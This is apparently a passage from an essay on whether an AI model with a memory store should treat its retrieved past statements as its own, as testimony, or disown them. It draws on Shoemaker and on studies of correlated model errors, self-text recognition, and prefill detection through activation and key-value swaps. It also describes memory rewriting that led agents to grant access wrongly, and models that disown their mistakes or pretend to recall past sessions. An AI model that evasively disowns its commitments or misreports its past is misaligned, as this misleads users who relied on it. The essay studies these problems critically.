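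The tenant's assistant has some of Shelby's difficulties. An entry that reads "remind tenant of appeal deadline" might record a promise, a task the assistant has already done, or a request from the tenant. Better labels can remove that ambiguity, but the entry still isn't the continuing commitment that Grünbaum describes, so the June assistant has to decide what to do about it. This weakens the argument, taken from Bratman, that an assistant should leave its settled plans alone, because in June the plan is a line of text, and an assistant weighing that line has already reopened the question.

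Perhaps the commitment is split between the store and the weights. The same weights can serve in both May and June, and training could give a model a steady tendency to carry out undertakings it finds recorded under its name. The note would then supply the content of the intention, and the weights would supply its stability. Grünbaum's short essay does not discuss this possibility, because people who leave themselves notes have no such arrangement. The tendency would make the assistant dependable, but it would be a policy for responding to notes, which is a way of handling testimony. If the company replaced the model between May and June, the new one might respond to the same note differently.

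### What agreement is worth

Treating the May verdict as testimony means giving it a definite weight. Barnett notes that a memory is only as reliable as the record of the earlier judgement and the judgement itself, so the weight of the tenant's verdict depends on how faithfully the memory layer stored it and how often such verdicts are right. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, and the memory layer reverses one verdict in ten by losing a word such as "not", the stored verdict is right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The calculations below assume a faithful record.

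Suppose the notice has a 50% chance of being valid before anyone reads it, and the May and June assistants are each right 80% of the time. In June the assistant reads the notice afresh and also finds it invalid. Its confidence should now depend on whether the two judgements could have been wrong independently.

If two judgements are each right 80% of the time and are independent, both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They therefore agree with probability 0.68, and the chance that they are right when they agree is 0.64/0.68, or about 94%. If one always copies the other, there is only one judgement and that chance stays at 80%. If one copies the other half the time, both are right with probability 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.72.

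| How often one judgement copies the other | Both right | Both wrong | Chance of being right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.64 | 0.04 | 94% |
| Half the time | 0.72 | 0.12 | 86% |
| Nine times in ten | 0.784 | 0.184 | 81% |
| Always | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% |

If the June reading comes out the other way, the chance that the notice is invalid is 50%. The judgements are equally reliable, so they cancel out. Occasional copying makes disagreement rarer but doesn't change this result. An assistant that holds to "invalid" because that is its established view is overconfident, and so is one that simply replaces the old verdict with the new one. Its best course is to recount the days carefully, or to tell the tenant that it has reached two different answers. (Whether models do weigh reports in this way is an empirical question, and the experiments on it come later.)

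### Why two runs of one model are weak corroboration

If the May verdict is in the prompt when the June assistant reads the notice, the assistant may copy the verdict or be influenced by it, so agreement between the two readings proves little. A developer can reduce this risk by having the model read the notice in a separate call that leaves out the record, then comparing its answer with the May verdict.

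But this doesn't make the two judgements independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that votes may not be statistically independent even if no voter influenced another. Voters may have seen the same evidence and learned the same concepts and methods, and such common causes usually make their errors coincide. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that the classical independence assumption requires the truth to be the latest thing that influenced all the votes. The May and June assistants share much more than the truth about the notice, since they use the same weights and may be reading the same photograph. If a shadow in the photograph hides a digit in the date, rereading the photograph will not recover the digit.

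In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 openly available models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They divided each error into a part shared by all of a model's answers to that question and a part specific to the single answer. The errors of two answers from the same model to the same question had a correlation of 0.906. At that level, thirty answers carry about as much information as 1.1 independent ones, and two answers carry about as much as 1.05 by the same formula. Averaging thirty answers reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single answer. The reduction would have been at least 74% if the model had not been biased on each question.

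In the tenant's example, the proportion of copying equals the correlation between the May judgement being right and the June judgement being right. If a correlation of 0.906 applied there, agreement between the two would raise the probability that they are right from 80% to about 81%. This is only an illustration, because the study used numerical estimates and models much smaller than those behind leading assistants. Fortuna and Bertalanič also found no sign that the answers influenced one another, since the remaining errors were uncorrelated once they allowed for the error that all of a model's answers to a question shared. The weights alone can therefore produce this dependence between sessions that exchange no text.

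When the researchers let groups of models see one another's answers and revise their own, three rounds of discussion reduced the spread of answers within a group by 93% but left the shared error unchanged. A June assistant that reconciles its answer with the May record might likewise become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

Asking a model the same question again is least useful for catching the mistakes it makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled fifteen more answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and called the error *self-consistent* if all fifteen repeated the same wrong answer. Larger models made fewer errors of other kinds, but their self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. On these errors, a method that detects mistakes by looking for disagreement between samples did about as well as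 guessing, or worse. If the assistant has a settled misconception about how to count a notice period, it will make the same mistake in June that it made in May.

A different model might provide a better check. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the correlation between answers from different models was 0.591, which would raise 80% to about 85% in the tenant's example. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), whose subject is closer to the tenant's problem, reports that models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

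The figures of 9.6% and 87% measure different things. Tan and colleagues counted every question on which the first model consistently failed, including those that the second answered correctly. The legal benchmark compared only models that had already failed, and a multiple-choice question offers few ways to be wrong. So a second model may often avoid the first one's mistake, but when it also fails, the two wrong answers can match and look like corroboration.

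A model from a different developer isn't necessarily independent either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they come from the same developer, and that more accurate models have more closely correlated errors. So if the company has upgraded the tenant's assistant since May, the new model's agreement with the old one is probably slightly stronger evidence than the same model repeating itself, and much weaker evidence than a second opinion from a housing adviser.

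### When the May session had more to go on

All this assumes that both assistants had the same evidence. Suppose that in May the tenant also showed the assistant a dated photograph of the notice arriving through her door, and that the record does not mention it. In June the assistant has the notice but no proof of when she received it. Its own reading still has an 80% chance of being right, but the May verdict had a 95% chance. If their errors are independent, the May verdict is right and the June reading wrong in 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 of cases, and the June reading is right and the May verdict wrong in 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. When the two disagree, the May verdict therefore has a 0.19/0.23, or 83%, chance of being right, and the assistant should prefer it to its own reading. If only the June assistant has the photograph, the same calculation favours the June reading.

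The June assistant may not know whether the May session had the photograph. If it thinks there is an even chance that it did, it should treat the May verdict as 87.5% reliable. When the two verdicts differ, the May verdict then has a 64% chance of being right, which is too close to even to act on when the tenant's home is at stake. Asking her when the notice arrived would help far more than further calculation.

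A memory layer can prevent much of this trouble by storing the evidence for a verdict along with the verdict. In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, Weatherson (2009) argues against a principle that he thinks many epistemologists rely on. The principle is roughly that once a rational person has judged a question on some evidence, that evidence gives no support beyond what the fact of her judgment already gives. If this were true, a store that kept only "notice invalid" would have lost nothing of value. The tenant's case supports Weatherson, because the June assistant could find the miscount from the date of receipt but not from the verdict alone.

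A bare verdict is therefore most useful when the tenant has lost the notice, and the assistant can then rely on it with roughly 80% confidence. When the notice is in the prompt and the May session saw nothing more, the verdict is useful mainly if it disagrees with the fresh reading, because the disagreement means one of them contains a mistake.

### What a promise is evidence of

The tenant's other retrieved statement, "I will remind you of the appeal deadline," seems to defeat this approach. It may help someone predict what the assistant will do, but the assistant can hardly decide whether to remind her by predicting whether it will. A promise is supposed to bind the person who made it, which evidence does not do.

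One possible answer is to treat intentions as advice. A post on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, proposes that people see memories as testimony from their past selves and intentions as commands or advice from them. Whether to carry out an intention would then depend partly on how good an adviser the past self was. This suits a private plan. If the May assistant noted that it should look up the landlord's other properties, the June assistant can drop the idea as a waste of time. But the assistant cannot drop a promise just because it was made for poor reasons.

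A better answer is to distinguish the promise from the *record* of the promise, as with the signed loan agreement in the case for adoption. Suppose the detective's old diary also contains "Promised the chief a written report by Friday". The entry is testimony to him, so he can ask whether the handwriting is his, whether he delivered the report, and whether the chief later told him not to bother. But if he did make the promise and it is still outstanding, he owes the chief a report, even if he thinks his former self had poor judgement.

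Barnett's point that being answerable for a diary entry does not make it believable also applies in reverse, since forgetting a promise does not cancel it. The June assistant can therefore treat the record as evidence of what it promised, on what terms, and whether the promise is still outstanding. The rules about promises separately determine what it should do about an outstanding promise.

This reply concedes that testimony cannot explain the obligation. The detective owes the report because he is the man who promised it. Counting the June assistant as bound requires some other reason, such as the tenant's reliance on an assistant that still answers her under the same name. But the defender of adoption needs that reason too, because a model does not become the party that made a promise by finding the promise in its prompt, whether we call that memory or reading.

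Grünbaum's worry about notes is also less serious for promises. When the June assistant finds the entry, it has to deliberate only about whether the record is accurate and the promise still outstanding, not about whether offering a reminder was a good idea. The tenant can also hold the assistant to its word, which gives the promise an outside source of stability that a private intention lacks. Grünbaum's argument still fully applies to the assistant's notes to itself, but usually nobody else loses much if the assistant changes its mind about those.

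Treating the record as testimony also protects the tenant when the record is wrong. A summary can turn "I could remind you, if you like" into "assistant will remind her", or attribute to the assistant an offer made by a friend she quoted. Such an error hardly matters for a reminder, since a needless mention of the deadline takes only a few seconds of her time. It matters more if the record wrongly includes a promise to write to the landlord on her behalf and accept his terms. An assistant that took that entry as its own commitment would send the letter, while one that treated it as a report would first ask her whether she had agreed to this.

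## The case for disowning a retrieved statement

An assistant that treats the May record as testimony may doubt it but still accepts that it matters. Disowning the record goes further. The denial can be true, depending on what the assistant is denying, but it looks evasive because the tenant was told that her notice was invalid, and in June nobody will admit to having said so.

When the June assistant disowns the statement, it might mean "I did not say that", "I have no memory of saying that", or "An assistant said that under this name, but I am not answerable for it". People easily tell these apart. A wedding guest may not remember a toast he gave. An interpreter remembers what she said but isn't answerable for whether it was true. A minister is answerable for a statement her office issued, even if she never saw it. Each denial therefore needs its own argument, since a good reason for one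 may not support the others.

### Who wrote the words

One reason for the model to say "I did not say that" is that the company replaced the model between May and June. If "I" means a particular set of weights, the new model can correctly say that it never judged the notice, as a doctor new to a practice can say that she didn't write an old prescription. The view that an agent is its memory, or partly its memory, implies the opposite. But the tenant is asking about the assistant she has been using, so the denial, though true, doesn't answer her question. The June model also can't know that it is new unless the memory layer labels each entry with the model that produced it.

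A better reason for a model to disown a retrieved statement is that a summariser wrote the words. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which use a language model to rewrite conversations as separate facts. When a user mentioned in passing that a colleague called Alice had become an administrator, both products stored this as an unqualified statement every time. A control system that kept the original wording never did.

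The rewriting did harm even when nobody was trying to deceive the system. Kwon wrote four sessions in which Alice really had been an administrator but later lost the role, outside the conversation. Both products kept the confident version in all four, and an agent that relied on it wrongly granted 69% of access requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the conversation included the correction, both products updated the entry and the agent granted none. The lost hedge matters because models grant fewer requests when a statement is hedged. All five models tested wrongly granted 81% of requests when given "Alice's clearance is admin". With "Alice is probably an admin", two granted none and the other three granted between 24% and 40%.

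These were small, constructed tests, and the remarks came from users, not the model. If memory products treat an assistant's words the same way, they could return "this looks invalid, if it reached you on the third" as "notice invalid". The June assistant could then truthfully deny having said that. But it would have said something close, so an honest assistant would add that the record may have dropped a condition and ask the tenant what she remembers.

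But denying everything in the record is a poor policy. Kwon also told the agents that their memory was unreliable and that they should refer any decision depending on it to someone else. This nearly eliminated wrong decisions, but the agents also referred every request when the memory was correct. When they could check the memory against a reliable staff directory, the three models tested decided every case correctly. In the tenant's case, the memory can be checked against the notice itself.

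### What remembering guarantees

A more general reason for a model to say "I have no memory of it" is that nothing persists between calls. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) calls memory features "retrieval, not retention". A defender of adoption may ask why retrieval isn't simply how such a system remembers. The best answer is in the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's *Persons and Their Pasts* (1970), although he was writing about people.

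Shoemaker compared two statements a man might make from memory, "I shouted that Johnson should be impeached" and "John shouted that Johnson should be impeached". The man may remember John's shout perfectly and still be wrong, because the person he saw only looked like John. He can also misremember his own shout, but if he remembers it fully and accurately, he cannot be wrong that he was the one who shouted. Shoemaker called this *immunity to error through misidentification*. It applies to what a person remembers "from the inside", as the one who acted. A man who remembers seeing someone blush in a mirror, and takes that person to be himself, lacks this immunity because he may have seen his twin.

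The guarantee depends on a condition we normally take for granted, that a person can remember only events she herself was aware of at the time. Shoemaker imagined a faculty called *quasi-memory*, which requires only that someone was aware of the event. A woman with this faculty might quasi-remember making a promise, from the inside and correctly in every detail, but be wrong that she made it.

He then considered a stricter version, in which the right kind of causal chain must connect her present state to the original experience. On this version, the promise can fail to be hers only if the chain has branched, as it would if a person split like an amoeba and both offshoots recalled her life. Since people don't split this way, their memories are immune in practice, though not as a matter of logic.

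### Why a retrieved "I said" has no such guarantee

A model that reads "I told the tenant that her notice is invalid" doesn't have even quasi-memory. Shoemaker presumed that knowledge inferred from diaries or photographs doesn't count as being just like memory. In a footnote he also described someone who told a friend about an event, then completely forgot it, and now knows about it only because the friend told him. His knowledge traces back to his own experience, but by the wrong route, so he doesn't remember the event. A memory layer is like the friend, because it gives the model a report of what the model said earlier.

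The word "I" in the record doesn't establish that the statement is the June model's own either. In a diary, "I" refers to whoever wrote the entry, and a reader has to work out who that was. The June model must likewise infer "I said this" from "the assistant said this", and that inference fails if a developer invented the turn or a summariser misattributed it. Better storage doesn't remove the problem, because even a verbatim transcript can leave open whether this model produced it.

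Branching, which Shoemaker treated as a fantasy for people, is also ordinary for software. Suppose the tenant opens the assistant on her phone and her laptop at once. Both sessions receive the May record, and neither has a better claim to be the one that spoke to her in May. Even if we counted the record as quasi-memory, the June assistant couldn't assume, as people do, that no branching has occurred.

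So the assistant can truthfully say that it has no memory, in Shoemaker's sense, of the statement. But that doesn't show that somebody else made it. People know their dates of birth from documents and other people's reports, and though this knowledge isn't immune to error, they are seldom wrong. A model can likewise have good evidence that it produced a statement.

This denial would need qualifying for a system that wrote each conversation into its weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models learned a series of facts by further training. The researchers measured the likelihood a model assigned to a sentence stating each fact, before and after learning it. For facts that a model had learned from repeated statements but could no longer give in answer to questions, about 69% of the original increase in likelihood remained.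 The failed answers often gave the most recently learned fact instead. An assistant built this way might deny any memory of the tenant's notice while the May session still influenced what it wrote.

For current designs, the denial is both true and useful, because the tenant learns from it what she needs to supply. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a user who asked a model to finish code that "you and i were working on earlier". The user seemed to expect the model to know the background, and the model asked for details without saying that it couldn't see the earlier conversation. In another case, a model appeared to play along with a user's reference to a past session. If the tenant's assistant plays along, she may assume that it knows about the deadline. But if the record is in the prompt, "I have no memory of that" is misleading on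 its own, because most people would think the assistant has no information about May.

### The man who did not own his memories

A person can know about his past without feeling that it is his. *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity* (Klein and Nichols, 2012) describes a patient known as R.B., a 43-year-old engineer who was hit by a car while cycling in 2002. For months afterwards, he could recall scenes from before the accident at will, and other people confirmed that they had happened, but he did not "own" them. Recalling a childhood day at the beach with his family, he said it was "as if I was looking at a photo of someone else's vacation." He owned the fact that he had a degree from MIT, but not his vivid memories of studying there. Ownership returned one memory at a time, in no apparent order, and after about eight months he owned them all.

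Klein and Nichols conclude that remembering has two parts, the content and a sense of "mineness", which normally occur together but can separate. They also use R.B.'s case to defend quasi-memory against the philosopher Marya Schechtman. She argued that an apparent memory that doesn't specify whose experience it was must either be a delusion or presuppose that the person remembering had the experience. Klein and Nichols reply that R.B.'s recollections were accurate, so they weren't delusions, and that he seemed to regard the child on the beach as a separate person.

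Roache, in *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity*, disagrees about what R.B. was missing. R.B. said that his scenes had "the feeling of imagining" and compared them to stories his parents might have told about their college days. Roache takes this to mean that the scenes didn't feel like memories at all, so the case doesn't show memories that are normal except for lacking a sense of ownership. She accepts that an occasional memory may lack the feeling of memory, but argues that memory in general could not, because remembering gives people knowledge of their past without inference. Someone whose memories never felt like memories would have to infer from other evidence, such as other people's reports, which scenes had happened, so her faculty would not be memory.

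The two accounts have different implications for labeling retrieved statements. If mineness is a separate component, a developer might hope to supply it by adding "you said this" to the retrieved line. But R.B. already had the equivalent of that label, since he said that "intellectually" he never doubted that the scenes were part of his life, and it did not restore the feeling of mineness. On Roache's account, the label only gives the model more to infer from, and a model that always has to infer its past isn't remembering it. Her argument therefore supports "I have no memory of it" more directly than the separate-component account does.

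Even R.B. had more than a model has, since he could relive the scenes. Klein and Nichols mention another patient who forgot most of his past and relearned it from other people. He knew that the facts were about him, but they felt like stories others had told him. A model reading its record is in about the same position.

One can also make the opposite mistake and treat testimony as memory. Roache recounts how the neurologist Oliver Sacks was certain he had seen a bomb fall near his family's house during the war, until a brother told him they had both been away at the time. Sacks had constructed the scene from another brother's letter. An assistant that reads a stored line and writes "I remember telling you that" makes a similar mistake, which is less excusable because the stored text is still in its context.

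### Agents without continuity

To say it is not answerable for a retrieved statement, a model needs a reason that goes beyond memory. Perrier and Bennett (2025) come closest to giving one in *Position*, though they discuss agency in general rather than past statements. They argue that people should stop treating language model agents as "normal agents". On their account, an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, stay the same agent from moment to moment, persist from one instance to the next, and be reasonably consistent. Humans meet these conditions through their bodies and unified minds, and corporations meet them through stable practices such as law. A language model is stateless, can answer the same question differently each time, and may change its answer when the prompt is reworded slightly.

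Perrier and Bennett argue that attaching a store doesn't solve this, because "Memory is just another form of context." The model's next reply may still contradict the record. A store can also make it harder to tell agents apart, since two agents may share a model and part of a store, and one agent may switch between stores. To the objection that people and companies vary too, they reply that a person persists however anyone describes her, whereas a language model agent's identity depends on a model that small changes in description can disrupt.

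The later paper *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) makes the argument more precise by distinguishing two ways an agent's name, role and constraints can be present. They *occur* in a stretch of activity if each is active at some step, and they are *co-instantiated* if all are active at the same step. An agent might have its name in the prompt at one step, its role at the next and its constraints at the one after. It could then answer a question about each correctly without ever acting under all three. Perrier and Bennett propose scoring agents by the share of stretches that meet each standard. If all three occur in nine stretches out of ten but are active together in only four, the scores are 0.9 and 0.4. The stricter score can never exceed the looser one.

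The same gap could affect the assistant's promise to the tenant. Her request for a letter may retrieve the verdict without the promise, so the assistant could state its promise accurately when asked and still fail to act on it. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) describes a related break in agents that summarise their own history, where the agents before and after the summary present as "two distinct entities".

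*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that a claim such as "this model has promised not to do that again" is "technically empty". A human counsellor who repeats a mistake is the same individual each time, so others can blame her and expect her to reform. With a language model, they can observe only patterns across many calls. But the paper also points out that the deployed product keeps a history in its logs and user profiles, and that responsibility for memory shifts to those outer layers.

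Statelessness alone shouldn't cancel answerability, because it would then let the assistant disown its verdict two minutes after giving it. The model is just as stateless between two turns of the May session as it is between May and June. The gap that Perrier and Bennett describe shows that an agent may be unreliable, but an unreliable agent can still be answerable. A man who can recite his promises but never thinks of them at the right moment is still bound by them. Their example of the corporation also shows that outside practices can give continuity to something without a body or a single mind. A company that keeps one name, one account and one record for the tenant has at least begun to establish such practices.

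Their argument is more persuasive as advice about what the assistant should have said in May. If it can't count on its own continuity, it should have told her then, "I may not be able to remind you, so put the date in your diary." The same disclaimer is much less useful in June, after she has relied on the promise.

### The forgotten signature

People hold one another to statements they signed and have since forgotten, such as the borrower's loan agreement in the case for adoption. Klein and Nichols remark that many philosophers would hold R.B. morally responsible for his past actions even if he had no sense that they were his. An assistant that disowns a statement therefore has to explain why its case is different.

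The assistant can still say "I have no memory of it," because this objection assumes that is true. But just as the borrower still has to pay after truthfully saying that she has forgotten, the assistant's lack of memory doesn't release it from any commitment.

The assistant can disown a retrieved statement if it has evidence that the record is wrong, just as a borrower can disown a loan by proving forgery. Having no memory of the statement is not such evidence. The assistant can also disown only what it never told the tenant. If a summariser changed "probably" to "certainly", the assistant can disown the certainty but is still responsible for the original claim. A change of model is not a defence either, for the same reason that a solicitor's successor honours her undertakings.

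The claim "I am not answerable for it" fails if its only ground is that the model remembers nothing. A defender can reply that the borrower is answerable because she is the person who signed, and that nobody has shown the June session to be the speaker from May. The reply is fair, since the signature example assumes the identity in dispute. But a lack of strict identity may not settle the matter. Shoemaker considered someone who remembers a cruel act from the inside and then discovers that, because of a split, another person remembers it too. He found it incredible that this discovery should remove all tendency to remorse. The model has no such memory, so his case supports only the limited point that responsibility can extend beyond strict identity.

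What remains of the denial is the claim that the company, not the model considered as a set of weights, is responsible to the tenant. That may be true, but the June assistant is speaking to her on the company's behalf, so the claim gives it no reason to ignore the statement. A hotel receptionist who finds a booking she didn't take can say she wasn't on duty that night, but she still has to find the guest a room.

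## Can a model tell its own past words from someone else's?

The June assistant has to identify who produced the May verdict before it can adopt it as its own or disown it as someone else's. The memory layer's label usually identifies the source, but labels can be missing or wrong. Waites's agent, for example, mistook a summary of its own conversation for a briefing. Without a trustworthy label, a model can either judge whether the words read like its own writing or check them against an internal trace of what it was about to say. Researchers have tested both methods, and the second depends on how much of the May session the memory layer retrieves.

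### Recognising a style

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, tested a small open chat model from Meta. They showed the model one text at a time, asked whether it had written the text, and counted how often it gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a human's. Guessing would score 50%. The model scored 66% on continuations of documents, 61% and 57% on two sets of news summaries, and 52% (indistinguishable from chance) on texts based on Wikipedia articles. The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, stayed at chance on all four, so this later training, called *post-training*, seems to teach a model a little about how it writes.

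Telling its own writing from other models' writing was harder. Given pairs of texts, the chat model could at first pick out its own, partly by choosing the longer one. Most of that ability disappeared when Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed the texts to the same length. This harder task is the one that matters to the tenant, because every likely author of her record is a language model. It might be the model that spoke to her in May, an earlier one, or the small model that writes the summaries.

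St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested up to 21 models and found that earlier studies disagreed largely because they asked the question in different ways. Models generally did better when they compared two texts than when they judged one, and better when the texts appeared in the user's message than when they appeared as the model's own earlier turns. Models also tended to claim whichever text they thought was better. In the two-text comparisons, how often a model judged its own text to be the better one accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in recognition scores, depending on the type of task. Models recognized their own text almost perfectly when the other text came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a much stronger one.

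Differences in quality don't fully explain how models recognize their own text. When both texts were in the user's message, estimated accuracy against rivals of equal strength on a public leaderboard was above chance for 21 of 23 model configurations. But when a single text appeared as the model's own earlier turn, the arrangement closest to a retrieved statement, 8 of 12 configurations were above chance, and all 12 were within five percentage points of chance.

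A model that uses quality to judge whether past words are its own will tend to disown its mistakes. If the May assistant miscounted the notice period, the June assistant may find the reasoning too careless to be its own and deny having written it, when the tenant is owed a correction. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar tendency in programming agents. Some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded.

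Other studies give little more reason for confidence. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written particular texts, and most rarely said yes. When asked which of the ten had written a text, the models did about as well as guessing. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) tested whether models are better at detecting machine-written text when they wrote it themselves. On average, they detected their own text no better than text from other models of the same generation, though four, including Claude Opus 4.7, did significantly better on their own.

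A model may also hold information about authorship that it doesn't report. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found that a classifier reading a model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, could separate the model's own news summaries from human ones, even when the summaries were very short. Ackerman and Panickssery found a direction in their model's activations that is associated with claiming authorship. At the best settings, adding it made the model claim texts that people had written, and subtracting it made the model deny writing its own texts. This also worked when they applied the direction only to the text the model was reading, not to its answer. The direction therefore acts like a label for the model's own writing, which researchers can also apply to text written by someone else.

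### What the model was about to say

A person who says the wrong word usually notices the slip without analysing her style, because the word isn't the one she meant. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether Claude models do anything similar. The model reads a sentence and has to say what word comes to mind. Lindsey fills in the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asks whether the model meant to say that or said it by accident. The model typically replies that it was an accident.

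The model could reach this answer in two ways. It could reread the sentence and work out from scratch what it would have said, or it could consult the prediction of the next word that it had already computed before "bread" appeared. To find out whether the earlier computation matters, Lindsey recorded the activations that go with the concept of bread and added them to the model's activations while it processed the original sentence. The text stayed the same, but the model's internal state now looked as if it had been about to say "bread".

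With this change, the model apologised less often and more often said that it had meant the word. It also invented reasons. In one case it explained why the sentence had made it think of bread, then conceded that the explanation was far-fetched.

Lindsey ran the test on 50 pairs of sentences and words, and used another Claude model to judge whether each reply was an apology. Several controls narrow down the cause:

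- Adding the activations for some other random word tested whether any disturbance at all would make the model more agreeable. The effect depended on the added concept matching the prefilled word.
- Adding the matching activations after the prefill, while the model read the question about whether it meant the word, had no similar effect. The concept had to be there beforehand.
- Asking the model to copy out the sentence checked that the added activations had not simply overwritten what it was reading.

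The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and many of the other Claude models showed it to a lesser degree. It appeared only when Lindsey added the activations in a range of layers a little past the middle of the model. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable, that the results may depend on the wording of the prompt, and that models don't encounter anything like these interventions in ordinary use. "Intention" may also mean very little here, because the simplest mechanism Lindsey suggests is a circuit that compares the word in the transcript with the model's stored predictions, which requires no rich awareness of having meant something.

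G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, located such a stored trace more precisely, in the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They first showed that the model settles on a topic early. Asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, the chat model gave much the same few answers over fifty attempts, while the base model gave widely varied ones. The pattern held in the seven other domains they tried, including sports, inventions and philosophers.

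They then told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its answer. The model had to answer the question and end with a verdict, "prefilled" or "not prefilled". In some runs they did write the start, for instance "Haggis is". In the five domains where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

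As a model processes text, it stores numbers for each piece of it in the *key-value cache*, and later steps look these up. G. and Lindsey replaced the numbers stored for the user's open question, "Think of a food", with those from a matching question that asked about haggis directly, and left the wording of the answer unchanged. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four of the five domains and to 0.16 in the fifth, so the model now accepted an opening it had not written.

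The reverse swap made the model reject its own words. The model chose a food without a prefill, and G. and Lindsey then gave it the numbers from the haggis question. In each of the eight domains, at least one timing of the swap led the model to report that somebody had prefilled the answer. The swap worked even when they made it after the model had finished answering and was about to assess itself, which suggests that the model makes the comparison when it needs the verdict. In these tests, the verdict depended on whether the stored trace matched the words, regardless of who had written them.

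The tests used eight simple topics and one model well behind the current frontier. Wang and colleagues inserted text into models' output without swapping any internal numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 recognized that 9% to 35% of the inserted passages arguing against its usual preference were not its own, depending on where they appeared in its output. It did not mistake any of its own text for inserted text. Results varied widely between models and settings.

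### Recognition that never reaches the answer

G. and Lindsey also found a sign of recognition without asking the models anything. They measured how uncertain five chat models were about each next word while reading answers to the same twenty questions. Each model was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The difference was close to zero in the smallest models tested and largest in those with about 70 billion parameters.

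This sign depends on where the text appears. In OLMo-3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from each stage of training, the base model did not show it. After the first stage of post-training, the model showed it only for text in the assistant's turn, and after the second stage, for text outside it too. Retrieved statements are often outside the assistant's turn, so two models could respond differently to the same record if their developers trained them differently.

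The model's explicit verdict about who wrote a text seems to use a different mechanism. G. and Lindsey split their swap into two parts, one that overlapped with the model's representations of uncertainty and surprise and one that didn't. Applying only the overlapping part left the verdict unchanged, while applying only the other part reproduced the full effect. A model can therefore react to its own text as familiar and still give the wrong answer when asked who wrote it.

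### What a reloaded transcript restores

None of these experiments involved memory between sessions. What follows is an inference from them and from the way models process text.

Apart from small numerical differences, the traces a model computes at any point depend only on its weights and the text up to that point. Suppose that in June the application reloads the whole May conversation into the same model, in the same format and under the same instructions. At the tenant's question, the model recomputes the same traces it computed in May. If those traces favored calling the notice invalid in May, they favor it again in June, and the May answer that follows in the reloaded conversation matches them. The same happens when a session pauses for two minutes, because the model then also rereads the whole history or reuses stored numbers equivalent to rereading it.

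An excerpt may keep the exact words "the notice is invalid", but if it leaves out the notice and the tenant's question, nothing in the prompt would have inclined the model to say them. The model computes traces as it reads the excerpt, but they are the traces of encountering a sentence in the middle of a conversation. How much is lost depends on what the excerpt omits. One that contained the notice, the question and the answer would preserve most of what mattered.

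A summary is further from the model's own words, since the model was never about to say "notice invalid" to the tenant. Even if the same model wrote the summary during compaction, the traces behind it depended on the full conversation, which is no longer in the prompt.

If the company has changed models, even a complete transcript doesn't restore the May traces. The new model computes its own traces, which reflect what it would have said, so a match shows only that the two models agree.

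| What the June model receives | Does it recompute the traces behind the May verdict? |
|---|---|
| Full transcript, same model and format | Yes, except those from private reasoning that the application discarded |
| Excerpt, same model | Partly, if the excerpt includes what the answer depended on |
| Summary or extracted record | No |
| Any of these, different model | No, it computes its own |

This gives a technical sense to the difference between remembering and reading. A model that reloads a full transcript is closer to remembering, because reloading restores the state from which it spoke as well as the words. A model that receives an excerpt or a summary is mostly reading. The full transcript also includes the notice, so the model has the grounds for its verdict, unlike Barnett's detective when he opens his diary. The case for adoption is therefore strongest for full transcripts, and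 a company that wants its assistant to stand behind an important statement has some reason to retrieve the whole exchange around it.

This inference can fail. If the May assistant counted the days in private reasoning that the application then discarded, the recomputed trace shows what the model would have said without counting. That might be "valid", and the model could then conclude that its own correct verdict came from someone else. The traces would also change if the standing instructions changed between May and June, or if the transcript were pasted into the tenant's message as a quotation. None of these studies measured how much the traces would change.

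A match also shows only that the model *would* have said something like this at that point. A developer could invent an in-character turn that matches just as well, even though the model never said it. So even a reloaded transcript lacks the guarantee that Shoemaker found in human memory.

### Having the transcript is not enough

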